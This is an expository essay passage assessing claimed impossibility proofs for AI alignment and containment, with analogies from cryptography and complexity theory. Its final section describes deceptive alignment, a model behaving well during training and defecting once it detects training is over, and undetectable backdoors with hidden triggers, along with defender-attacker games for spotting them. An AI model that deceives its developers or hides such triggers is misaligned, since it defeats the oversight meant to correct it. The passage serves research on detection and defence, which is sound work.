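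Dwork says that the impossibility result motivated differential privacy, although the noise technique came from earlier work. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) adds that the result still applies to differential privacy. Differential privacy always limits the effect of a person's record on the output, but it limits what an attacker can learn about that person only under restrictions on the attacker's background knowledge, for instance if people's records are statistically independent.

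The US Census Bureau adopted a version of differential privacy for the 2020 census. It had previously protected people by swapping the records of similar households in nearby areas. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) describes how a team at the Bureau tested that approach on the 2010 census, from which the agency had released about 150 billion statistics. The team used a small part of the published tables to reconstruct a record of each person's location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When most adult ages were grouped into short ranges, 91.8% of these records matched the confidential ones exactly. The reconstructed records had no names, but an attacker could try to add them from commercial databases.

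### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One problem in NP is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of a hundred positive and negative integers add up to zero. Checking a proposed selection takes at most 99 additions, but the obvious way to find one is to try up to 2^100 selections. Every problem in P is also in NP. Stephen Cook asked in 1971 whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it either way.

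They have, however, proved a good deal about why it is hard to prove. The oldest of these results uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions of one fixed kind in a single step. An argument relativises if it remains valid when every program it mentions can consult the same oracle. Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide which programs eventually stop relativises. It supposes that such a program exists, then builds a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and does the opposite. The argument doesn't depend on how either program works inside, so it also applies to programs with an oracle.

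In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed two oracles, one that makes P equal NP and one that makes them differ. The first can solve any problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so programs that use it can solve problems as easily as they can check solutions. The second stores, for each length, either one hidden string or none. Checking a proposed string takes one question, but finding out whether there is a hidden string of 100 bits can take 2^100 questions. A relativising proof that P equals NP would also apply to programs with the second oracle, where the conclusion is false, and a relativising proof that they differ would fail in the same way with the first. No relativising proof can therefore settle the question, which rules out most of the methods that complexity theorists had at the time.

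The hidden string works much like α, the secret input in the obfuscation proof. An attacker who can only query a program can't tell whether it responds to α or never responds at all. Barak and colleagues show that their theorem does not relativise, which makes sense because the attack depends on having the program's text.

For some years, theorists had few good examples of arguments that avoided this barrier. A famous one came in 1990, when Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a checker of the correct answer, where the checker has limited time but may ask random questions. Researchers already knew of an oracle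 for which the two classes differ, so no relativising argument could have proved them equal.

The proof avoids the oracle barrier because it uses the exact form of a logical formula. It translates the formula into ordinary algebra, so that "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The checker can then substitute other numbers, such as x = 3 and y = 5, which give −12. This value has no logical meaning, but it helps to catch a lying prover. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most 10, agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover sends a false polynomial and the checker tests it at one of a million values chosen at random, it passes with probability at most one in 100,000. An oracle has no formula to translate, so the proof does not carry over to computations that use one.

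This raised hopes that algebra might also settle P versus NP. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that algebra alone can't. They considered programs that can consult both an oracle and a polynomial that extends it to other numbers, as in the example above. The proof of IP = PSPACE still works in this setting (they say it "algebrizes"), but P equals NP for some oracles and not for others.

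In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich published a different barrier, which affects attempts to show that P and NP differ by proving that some problem in NP needs large circuits. Such proofs usually find a property that most functions have and that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural if a computer can also test for the property efficiently, given the function's full table of values. But cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute functions that look completely random. The test would distinguish these functions from truly random ones, because they would always fail it and a truly random function would usually pass. If the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can succeed. The barrier depends on a hardness assumption, which is rather awkward because the hardness that theorists are trying to prove blocks this way of proving it.

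Christiano is probably thinking of results like these when he says in *My research methodology* that P versus NP has at least produced "consolation prizes". He accepts that worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, but thinks such cases are rare and the work would still be worthwhile. Theorists learned from the barriers which kinds of argument to stop trying. The equivalent for alignment would be a proof that certain kinds of argument can neither produce a secure method nor show that none exists. Researchers could use that, but a government would still not know how large a handicap to prepare for.

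### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers knew how to divide any angle into two equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. They also wanted to divide any angle into three, but for some two thousand years nobody found a method or proved that there was none. Pierre Wantzel published a proof in 1837 that no method works for every angle.

He translated the problem into algebra. Each step with compass and straightedge amounts to arithmetic and square roots, so any length constructed this way must satisfy an equation with rational coefficients that can't be factored and whose degree is a power of two. Trisecting a 60° angle would mean constructing the cosine of 20°, which satisfies 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. This equation can't be factored and has degree 3, so the construction is impossible.

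The proof rules out a method that trisects every angle, but some angles, such as a right angle, are easy to trisect. It applies only to an unmarked straightedge and compass, and Archimedes had a method that used a marked ruler. It also doesn't rule out close approximations. Since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … equals 1/3, repeated bisection can get as close as anyone likes to a third of an angle. For a 60° angle, the first four terms give 19.92° instead of 20°.

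The Greeks lacked the algebra to state the proof, and they could not have known that this was what they lacked. The long wait is little evidence that the proof is hard, since a student can now follow it in an afternoon. No obstruction was visible to a geometer in 200 BC, but that gave him almost no evidence about whether a method existed.

### How much this says about alignment

| Goal | First proposed | Outcome | Wait |
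|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box obfuscation of all programs | 1976, informally | Impossible (2001) | 25 years |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | 2001 | Possible under hardness assumptions (2020) | 19 years |
| Statistics that reveal nothing new about anyone | 1977 | Impossible for useful databases (2006) | 29 years |
| Settling P versus NP | 1971 | Open, with barriers from 1975, 1994 and 2008 | 55 years so far |
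| Trisecting any angle with compass and straightedge | Ancient Greece | Impossible (1837) | About 2,000 years |

Obfuscation and privacy support Christiano's view fairly well. In both fields, theorists answered the original question within three decades, and the impossibility proof helped them find a goal they could reach. The height example shows that a database can harm a person who isn't in it, so differential privacy measures only the difference that her record makes. But the new goals are much weaker. If alignment research went the same way, it might replace "the system never turns against us" with an achievable goal that fewer people would find reassuring.

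The record is also biased, because theorists choose what to work on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theorists can settle 90% of 100 tractable questions in a career and 20% of 100 intractable ones, or 55% overall. If they choose 90 tractable questions and 10 intractable ones, they will settle 83% and come to feel that most questions can be settled. Christiano acknowledges in *My research methodology* that academics usually choose problems for their tractability. He and his colleagues chose alignment because it matters, so in this example 55% would be a better guide for them than 83%.

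People also remember settled questions better, which adds to the bias. Textbooks are full of theorems, while a question that a few people worked on for a year and dropped is usually forgotten. Obfuscation and differential privacy are well known partly because somebody settled them.

Proving that no secure alignment method is efficient could be hard, because complexity theorists have had the least success with proofs that no efficient method exists. They can't yet show that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, which appears to be much larger. The two impossibility proofs for obfuscation and privacy avoid this difficulty, because an attacker succeeds by running one program on another or by combining two pieces of information. An obstruction to alignment might be similarly simple. If it isn't, researchers can probably expect at best a result that depends on hardness assumptions, which would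 still be valuable.

Alignment also lacks the exact definitions that theorists rely on. Dalenius's condition and semantic security show why this matters. Informally, both require roughly that an observer learn nothing new from what he sees. Ciphers can meet this requirement but databases can't, and theorists could show this only after defining the attacker, his background knowledge and what counts as useful. Strong intuitions about whether a goal is feasible are therefore weak evidence while the goal is vague, and this applies to Yudkowsky's pessimism as much as to Christiano's optimism.

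Christiano replies that early cryptographers also worked from intuition before they had definitions, as did the inventors of interactive and zero-knowledge proofs, who started with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning". (A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else.) He thinks theorists now leave this stage quickly partly because their taste has shifted away from work that is hard to formalise. Cryptographers had a definition of semantic security six years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, while alignment researchers have gone longer than that since 2017 without an agreed definition of egregious misalignment. But Christiano doubts that this comparison is fair, because very few people have worked on alignment in his way.

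The cryptography precedent shows that a vague problem can become exact, but cryptography's concepts were easier to define because messages, keys and programs are already mathematical objects. Christiano concedes that a theorist can specify a troublesome graph completely, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world, and that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He considers this mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the whole graph either. Still, a theorist who doubts a colleague's sketch can ask to see the whole graph, while people who disagree about whether an AI would deceive its makers have no comparable way to settle the question.

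## Claims that alignment is impossible in general

Some researchers think an obstruction of the kind Christiano is looking for already exists, and that it applies to every possible method. Their arguments come from computability theory, complexity theory and the study of how people choose. Several rest on theorems, but a theorem about all programs may have little bearing on the particular program a developer chooses to build.

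### No program can judge every program

Some properties of a program depend only on what it outputs for each input. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide which programs have it. "Never outputs LAUNCH" is a property of this kind. "Never outputs a harmful instruction" would be another if harm were precisely defined.

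The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can decide which programs eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a checker for "never outputs LAUNCH" and wanted to know whether a program T stops on an input I. They could write a new program, W, that does the following:

1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Output LAUNCH.

W outputs LAUNCH only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on W would reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no program can determine this for every T, so the checker can't exist. For another property, step 2 copies a program that differs in that property from one that runs forever without output.

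For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. W is then safe only if no such number exists. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that none does but haven't proved it, and a perfect checker would have to settle the question.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human. Containing it means deciding whether running its program on data about the world would harm people, and blocking the run if it would. The proof uses a program like W that harms people instead of printing LAUNCH, so no checker can make this decision in every case. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence can run any program on any input and that at least one of its operations harms people, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment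 problem in general.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied a month later. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that developers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system does what its designers intended.

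This distinction doesn't fully answer the argument, because the program in the proof is also a particular program, and the difficulty comes from its inputs. If a user tells an AI assistant to run a program T and send an email when it finishes, even someone who knows the assistant's code perfectly can't always tell whether it will ever send the email. CSER therefore adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that useful work doesn't require running them. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for the ones they choose.

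Developers could also let an AI run any program but limit what those programs can do. A web browser runs scripts written by strangers and can't predict which will stop, but it doesn't give them any command for deleting the user's files.

Another solution is to let the control method stop some harmless runs as well as every harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues require it to allow all harmless runs. Without that requirement, the method could demand a proof of safety for each program, since checking a finished proof is a routine computation. It would reject W without having to settle the question about primes. It would also reject many useful programs whose safety nobody had managed to prove, so the problem becomes how much usefulness is lost.

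The published 2021 paper concedes that some programs remain predictable despite the halting problem, and that a checker allowed to make mistakes might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though not zero. The abstract of the first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), claimed that containment was impossible, while the 2021 abstract makes that claim about "total containment".

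They still reject formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input. This is a serious practical objection, but it no longer depends on Rice's theorem. CSER also accepts that a program may be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

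An example in the 2021 paper shows how much can be done without a general procedure. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

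### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) adapt Turing's argument to show that no verifier can correctly judge the alignment of every AI. Their counterexample is a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Since nobody has to build such a model, they recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties.

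The property they care about most is that the system always stops. A standard neural network always does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. Suppose its inputs are L bits long and a "judge" function can determine whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A developer could then find out for certain whether the network is aligned by trying all 2^L inputs. For a 20-character message (160 bits), this would take about 5 × 10^31 years at a billion inputs per second. Running the judge on each output as it appears, and replacing any unacceptable output with one known to be acceptable, takes much less computation.

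Such a filter is only as reliable as its judge, and Melo and colleagues assume that a good judge already exists. A filter that judged by human ratings would let through the staged scene in Christiano's failure story. Melo and colleagues say that halting "does not guarantee their alignment" and only makes the question of alignment decidable.

An agent calls a model in a loop, which may run forever even if each call halts. Melo and colleagues suggest two remedies, a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps and an objective that penalizes delay. The objective is U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter works whatever the model has learned, but the penalty works only if the model pursues U. Ensuring that trained models pursue the objective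 they are given is the problem the proposal was meant to address.

Halting alone also doesn't make a system's properties decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and output LAUNCH if T has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs LAUNCH means deciding whether T ever stops. The inputs must also have a maximum length, as they do in the neural network example. A step counter effectively sets one, since a program can read only so much before its time runs out. But a system can do a lot of damage before it stops, or start another program that keeps running afterward.

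### Safe policies are rare and hard to check

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that alignment through machine learning contains a logical contradiction, and supports this with five groups of theorems. Its central argument is that developers use machine learning because nobody can write down all the rules for behaving well in the real world. But to teach a system those rules safely, developers would need examples that show each rule's limits in every context, and they could produce those examples only if they already knew the rules.

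The last step is too strong. People can label photographs of cats without being able to define a cat, and networks trained on those labels recognise cats they have never seen. The argument is stronger against a guarantee for every possible input, because a network may generalise badly to inputs unlike its training examples. This is a good reason to doubt that examples alone can make a system secure, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

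The theorem about checking uses coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof (in NP, every "yes" does). Safety checking is in coNP because a single input that makes a system misbehave proves that the system is unsafe. Yao shows that safety checking is also coNP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in coNP.

The proof takes any logical formula with true-or-false variables and constructs a policy, a rule for choosing an output for each input. The policy acts safely when the variables make the formula true and unsafely when they make it false, so it is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. An efficient checker that worked for all policies could therefore recognise every formula that is always true, and most complexity theorists believe that no efficient program can do this.

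This theorem concerns a checker that must handle any policy it receives, but a developer can choose a policy that is easy to check. Melo and colleagues describe an image classifier that reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat. If its last step maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, a developer can be sure that the output is always a valid probability without examining the rest of the network. Designing an equally simple guarantee that a system will never deceive its makers is an unsolved problem, and the theorem doesn't settle whether it can be done.

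Yao also claims that checking stays hard when a small error rate is acceptable. Yao argues that society will tolerate about one failure in a billion from a very powerful system, and that this tolerance is low enough to keep checking hard for any sufficiently complex system. However, the proof covers only tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the input length in bits. One in a billion is below 2^(−m) only if m is at most 29, and a computer can easily test all 2^29 (about 537 million) inputs. The bound shrinks as m grows, so the proof stops covering a tolerance of one in a billion as systems become more complex, contrary to Yao's claim.

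If inputs arrive at random, three billion tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. The theorem therefore matters most for the security requirement, where inputs are not random.

The paper's best-known claim is that safe policies have measure zero. A set has measure zero if a randomly chosen point has no chance of landing in it, as with an infinitely thin line on a dartboard. Yao claims this for the settings, or parameters, of a common type of neural network, and counts a network as robustly safe if its safety margin is at least some amount ε. In the proof, Yao notes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters and concludes that an arbitrarily small change can turn any safe network into an unsafe one.

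The safe set does not have measure zero if some network in it has margin to spare. Suppose ε is 0.1, the network's margin is 0.3, and the margin falls by at most 2 for each unit of change in the parameters. Every network within 0.1 units then has a margin of at least 0.1, so it is safe too. These networks fill a ball in parameter space, which has positive volume.

An experiment in the same paper also suggests that safe policies are merely rare. Yao generated 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. The theorem uses a different standard, so this result doesn't strictly contradict it. But someone who picked these policies at random would find an acceptable one after about 270 attempts on average.

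Safe policies could be extremely rare and training could still find one, because training doesn't pick policies at random. An argument from rarity alone would also rule out almost everything that machine learning already does. For example, there are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no to every ten-bit number, and Yao notes that if only one of them is safe, it makes up about one part in 10^308. The function that answers whether the number is greater than 500 is just as rare, yet a small network can easily learn it.

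It would matter much more if training tended to lead away from safe policies. Yao also claims this, arguing that capability comes from learning broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions to them. The paper supports the claim with a few sentences of informal argument, too little for such an important conclusion. Its discussion section is more cautious than its abstract and calls the results "not a declaration of impossibility". It recommends, among other options, developing systems that are safe by construction.

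### Filters and unprovable truths

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a narrower meaning of alignment, in which a chatbot is aligned if it answers acceptable prompts and blocks those its operator's policy forbids. Vassilev argues that any set of rules will let some forbidden prompts through. The argument is based on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any fixed system for checking proofs leaves some truths unproved.

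The statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer.

Now let n be a million, and suppose a checker can confirm a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then go through all possible proofs and output the first x for which the checker accepts one. This program needs about 20 bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code for the search, so it can be much shorter than a million bits. It would output an x that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't confirm any statement of this kind when n is large enough.

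This unprovable truth is about the length of the programs that output x, not about whether the policy forbids x. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, but one line of code can block them all. The search program in the proof even relies on being able to list the forbidden prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that some forbidden prompts must get past the block does not follow.

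The paper contains a better argument for that conclusion. Its example is the prompt "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history or a request for help with a robbery. If a historian and a thief type the same words, a filter that uses only the text has to treat them alike. Better analysis of the text can't solve this, but knowing something about the user might. Vassilev also says the theorems leave room for practical defences, and recommends searching for new attacks and updating the rules to cover them.

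Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) note in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that if training only makes harmful outputs less likely, their probability never reaches exactly zero. In their experiments, giving the safety filters more computation reduced the rate of harmful outputs until it levelled off above zero. They used keywords to identify harm, which can also flag harmless text, so part of the remaining rate may be measurement error. Most people also don't need a probability of exactly zero, since 10^(−30) would do just as well in practice.

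### Inferring what people want

An AI that tries to infer what people value from what they do faces a difficulty similar to the filter's, because very different wishes can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study such systems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The inference is easy if people always choose what is best for them, but people make mistakes, so the system has to infer both what they value and how they go wrong.

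Suppose that Sam smokes every day. All of these explanations fit:

| What Sam values | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|
| Smoking | He picks whatever he values most |
| Being a non-smoker | He tries to pick what he values most but gives in to cravings |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine |
| Avoiding cigarettes above all | He always picks whatever he values least |

Armstrong and Mindermann write R for a person's reward function, which is how much he values each action in each situation. A "planner" p turns a reward function into behaviour, so the person's behaviour is p(R). Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

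They also define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the opposite reward function gives

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A rational person who values R and a perfectly anti-rational person who values −R therefore do exactly the same things. An observer can't tell them apart by watching more, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

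Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. A strict enough preference for short programs might still penalize those extra symbols.

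But some bad explanations are simpler than the true one, so a preference for simplicity favours them. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The explanation that Sam follows a fixed routine contains very little else. The true explanation must also identify which parts of his behaviour are mistakes, and this takes extra information.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Sam is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the result holds in any reasonable language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

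Choosing the wrong explanation of behaviour can lead to large losses. An earlier theorem measures these by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available one. Whatever plan the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Behaviour alone excludes no reward function, so the AI can't rule this one out. If the largest possible regret is 100 units, for example, the AI can't rule out a regret of at least 50.

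The theorem shows that the AI also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about people's values or about how they err that observation can't supply. One common choice is to assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. If Sam values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, he picks tea 73% of the time. If his values were −2 and −1, he would pick it 27% of the time. Observing his choices at a few hundred breakfasts would be enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

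This assumption can also mislead an AI. An AI that treats mistakes as random would conclude from Sam's years of smoking that he wants to smoke, even if he has been trying to stop the whole time. Asking him helps only if the AI assumes that he is sincere and knows what he wants, because his answers are also behaviour that it has to interpret.

People do make judgements like this about one another, and often agree on who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. An AI trained on human writing might learn what those assumptions are, but its designers would still have to decide that it should rely on them.

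This raises a difficulty for Christiano, who expects scalability to exclude hand-built starting assumptions about human values. The two positions are compatible if a few general assumptions are enough, for instance that an operator who says "stop" wants the system to stop. This assumption is about how to interpret people and doesn't require a list of their values. The theorem doesn't establish how much an AI must assume, so researchers can still look for a small set of assumptions that keeps working as systems improve.

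### Who has to prove what

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think people can control highly capable AI. He says researchers assume this is possible, but nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument for it. According to Yampolskiy, standard practice in computer science is to show that a problem is solvable before investing resources in it.

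Christiano, by contrast, thinks researchers should by default try to meet the three requirements until they find an obstruction. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's similar point that saying nobody can build a friendly AI is a claim about every possible design, which one working example would refute. Yudkowsky also notes that "impossible" can mean either that someone has a proof from stated assumptions or just "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims to show impossibility in the first sense and concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe.

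His burden of proof is hard to defend as a rule for research. Often the only known way to show that something is possible is to do it. Diffie and Hellman couldn't show in 1976 that public-key encryption was possible, so under this rule nobody should have worked on it. Computer scientists check whether a problem is already known to be unsolvable, but they don't usually wait for a proof that it can be solved before working on it.

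The rule makes much more sense for deployment than for research. Researchers who work on an infeasible goal lose some years and may learn why it is infeasible, but if a company releases an AI that nobody can control, the damage may be permanent. In medicine, a company may already study a drug without knowing whether it works, but can't sell it until trials show that it does. Governments could treat AI the same way, with Christiano's default guiding what researchers attempt and Yampolskiy's guiding what companies may release.

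They would still have to decide what counts as showing that a system is controllable. Yampolskiy says there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. But even a method that satisfied Christiano would lack a proof of safety. A regulator who demanded certainty would reject it and every other method, while one who set a maximum acceptable risk might approve it.

Yampolskiy also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controls it should also control weaker systems. But he accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and a wide range of systems lies between that program and a self-improving superintelligence. A proof that nobody could control the most extreme system would not settle how capable a system developers could safely build.

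Research is harder to separate from deployment when researchers have to build a dangerous system to study it. An AI that can escape a laboratory can do harm before anyone decides to release it, so the burden of proof would have to apply to some experiments too.

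## Hidden triggers in trained models and the security requirement

The arguments in the previous section cover so many programs that we can conclude little from them about any particular one. A narrower question has led to a more informative theorem. If a model behaves well on almost every input and badly on a rare one, can anyone recognise the rare input when it arrives?

### Why tests miss a rare trigger

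A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger and normally on all others. A contractor who trains a model for a customer could insert one. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoors with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is being trained, then stops behaving well when it notices clues that training is over. Nobody inserts a backdoor in deceptive alignment, but developers face much the same problem as the customer.

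If the trigger is a 100-bit code, testers have no realistic chance of finding it by trial and error. Jacob Hilton, who worked on this problem at ARC, says in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024) that training on human feedback improves a model's average behaviour but gives no good guarantee about the worst case.

Inspecting the model before using it may not help either. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that someone who controls the training of a certain simple type of model can hide a backdoor in it. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights.

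Developers may not need to answer such a general question, though. If they can recognise the trigger when it arrives, they can refuse to run the model on that input. They might also clean a model without finding out whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this efficiently for some simple functions, such as those that are almost linear.

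### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies recognising the trigger as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both players know the class of allowed functions, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
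2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but the chance that it disagrees with f on a random input can be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender examines the function's full description and the input, and says which pair it is.

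A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is "ε-defendable" with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger x*. Otherwise the game can be hopeless for the defender, even with a very simple class such as the functions that output 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random string, so that the backdoor removes an exception instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with its single 1 in a random place and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, and so couldn't tell which function it had been given.

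In the analogy with deceptive alignment, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input that reveals that training is over. Christiano and colleagues say the analogy is flawed because x* is not drawn at random. This flaw affects how useful their positive results are.

### Defence with unlimited computation

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, it contains a function that outputs those values. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

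Consider rules of the form "output 1 if the temperature is at least t". For a single temperature, some rule outputs 1 and another outputs 0. But no rule outputs 1 at 10° and 0 at 20°, so the class can't shatter two temperatures and its VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "output 1 if the temperature is between a and b" can produce all four combinations of outputs at 10° and 20°, but not 1, 0, 1 at 10°, 20° and 30°, so their VC dimension is 2. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly similar to its number of parameters.

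Let d be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computation can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is well above 1/d, the defender may do no better than guessing.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input. The defender runs the given function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and evaluates it on the suspicious input. The sample will probably miss the few inputs that the attacker altered, so the new function resembles the original. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the result differs from the given function's output.

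Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has at most about a one in five chance of including an altered one. An older theorem guarantees that some learning method, given a sample this size, makes wrong predictions at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%, of the time. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 99.8% of games.

If ε is 1% instead, the attacker can use 100 equally likely inputs that the class shatters and change the answer on just one. Every pattern of answers on those inputs belongs to some function in the class, so the altered function looks no stranger than the original.

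This threshold seems favourable for detecting deceptive alignment. Assuming that developers increase training data roughly in proportion to model size, a deceptive model that differed from a cooperative one on much more than 1/d of inputs would misbehave often during training, and training would correct it. But ARC doubts that the voting strategy would work against deceptive alignment. Voting works because a random sample is unlikely to include a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Training new models to check the old one could also make the new ones deceptive in the same way.

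### Defence in a reasonable time

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders limited to polynomial time. Under a standard definition, a class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation to it. They show that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough, because a defender can use such an algorithm in the voting strategy.

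The reverse is not true. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. The defender still wins easily, because any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f. The example is contrived and relies on an imaginary device that supplies random answers.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A program evaluates one by checking one bit of the input at each branch and going left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the steps.

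In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a leaf 30 steps down receives one in 2^30 random inputs, so all the leaves at least that deep together receive fewer than one in a million. Suppose the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2^60, and the trigger reaches a leaf a steps down in the original tree and b steps down in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along either path. That is at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 60. The trigger was random, so a is almost certainly below 30, and b is therefore above 30. A defender who flags every input that takes 30 steps or more in the altered tree will almost always be right.

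This takes one evaluation of the tree, while any learning algorithm needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They think mechanistic defences are more likely than learning to work against deceptive alignment, since a defender might spot the part of a model that determines whether the model is still in training. But they have few examples of such defences.

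Their negative result concerns polynomial-size circuits, networks of simple logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, then for every polynomial-time defender there is some attacker against which it can't do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even when the attacker changes the answer on only one input out of 2^n. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win the same game, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially. So the circuit's description contains enough information to expose the trigger, but extracting it takes too long.

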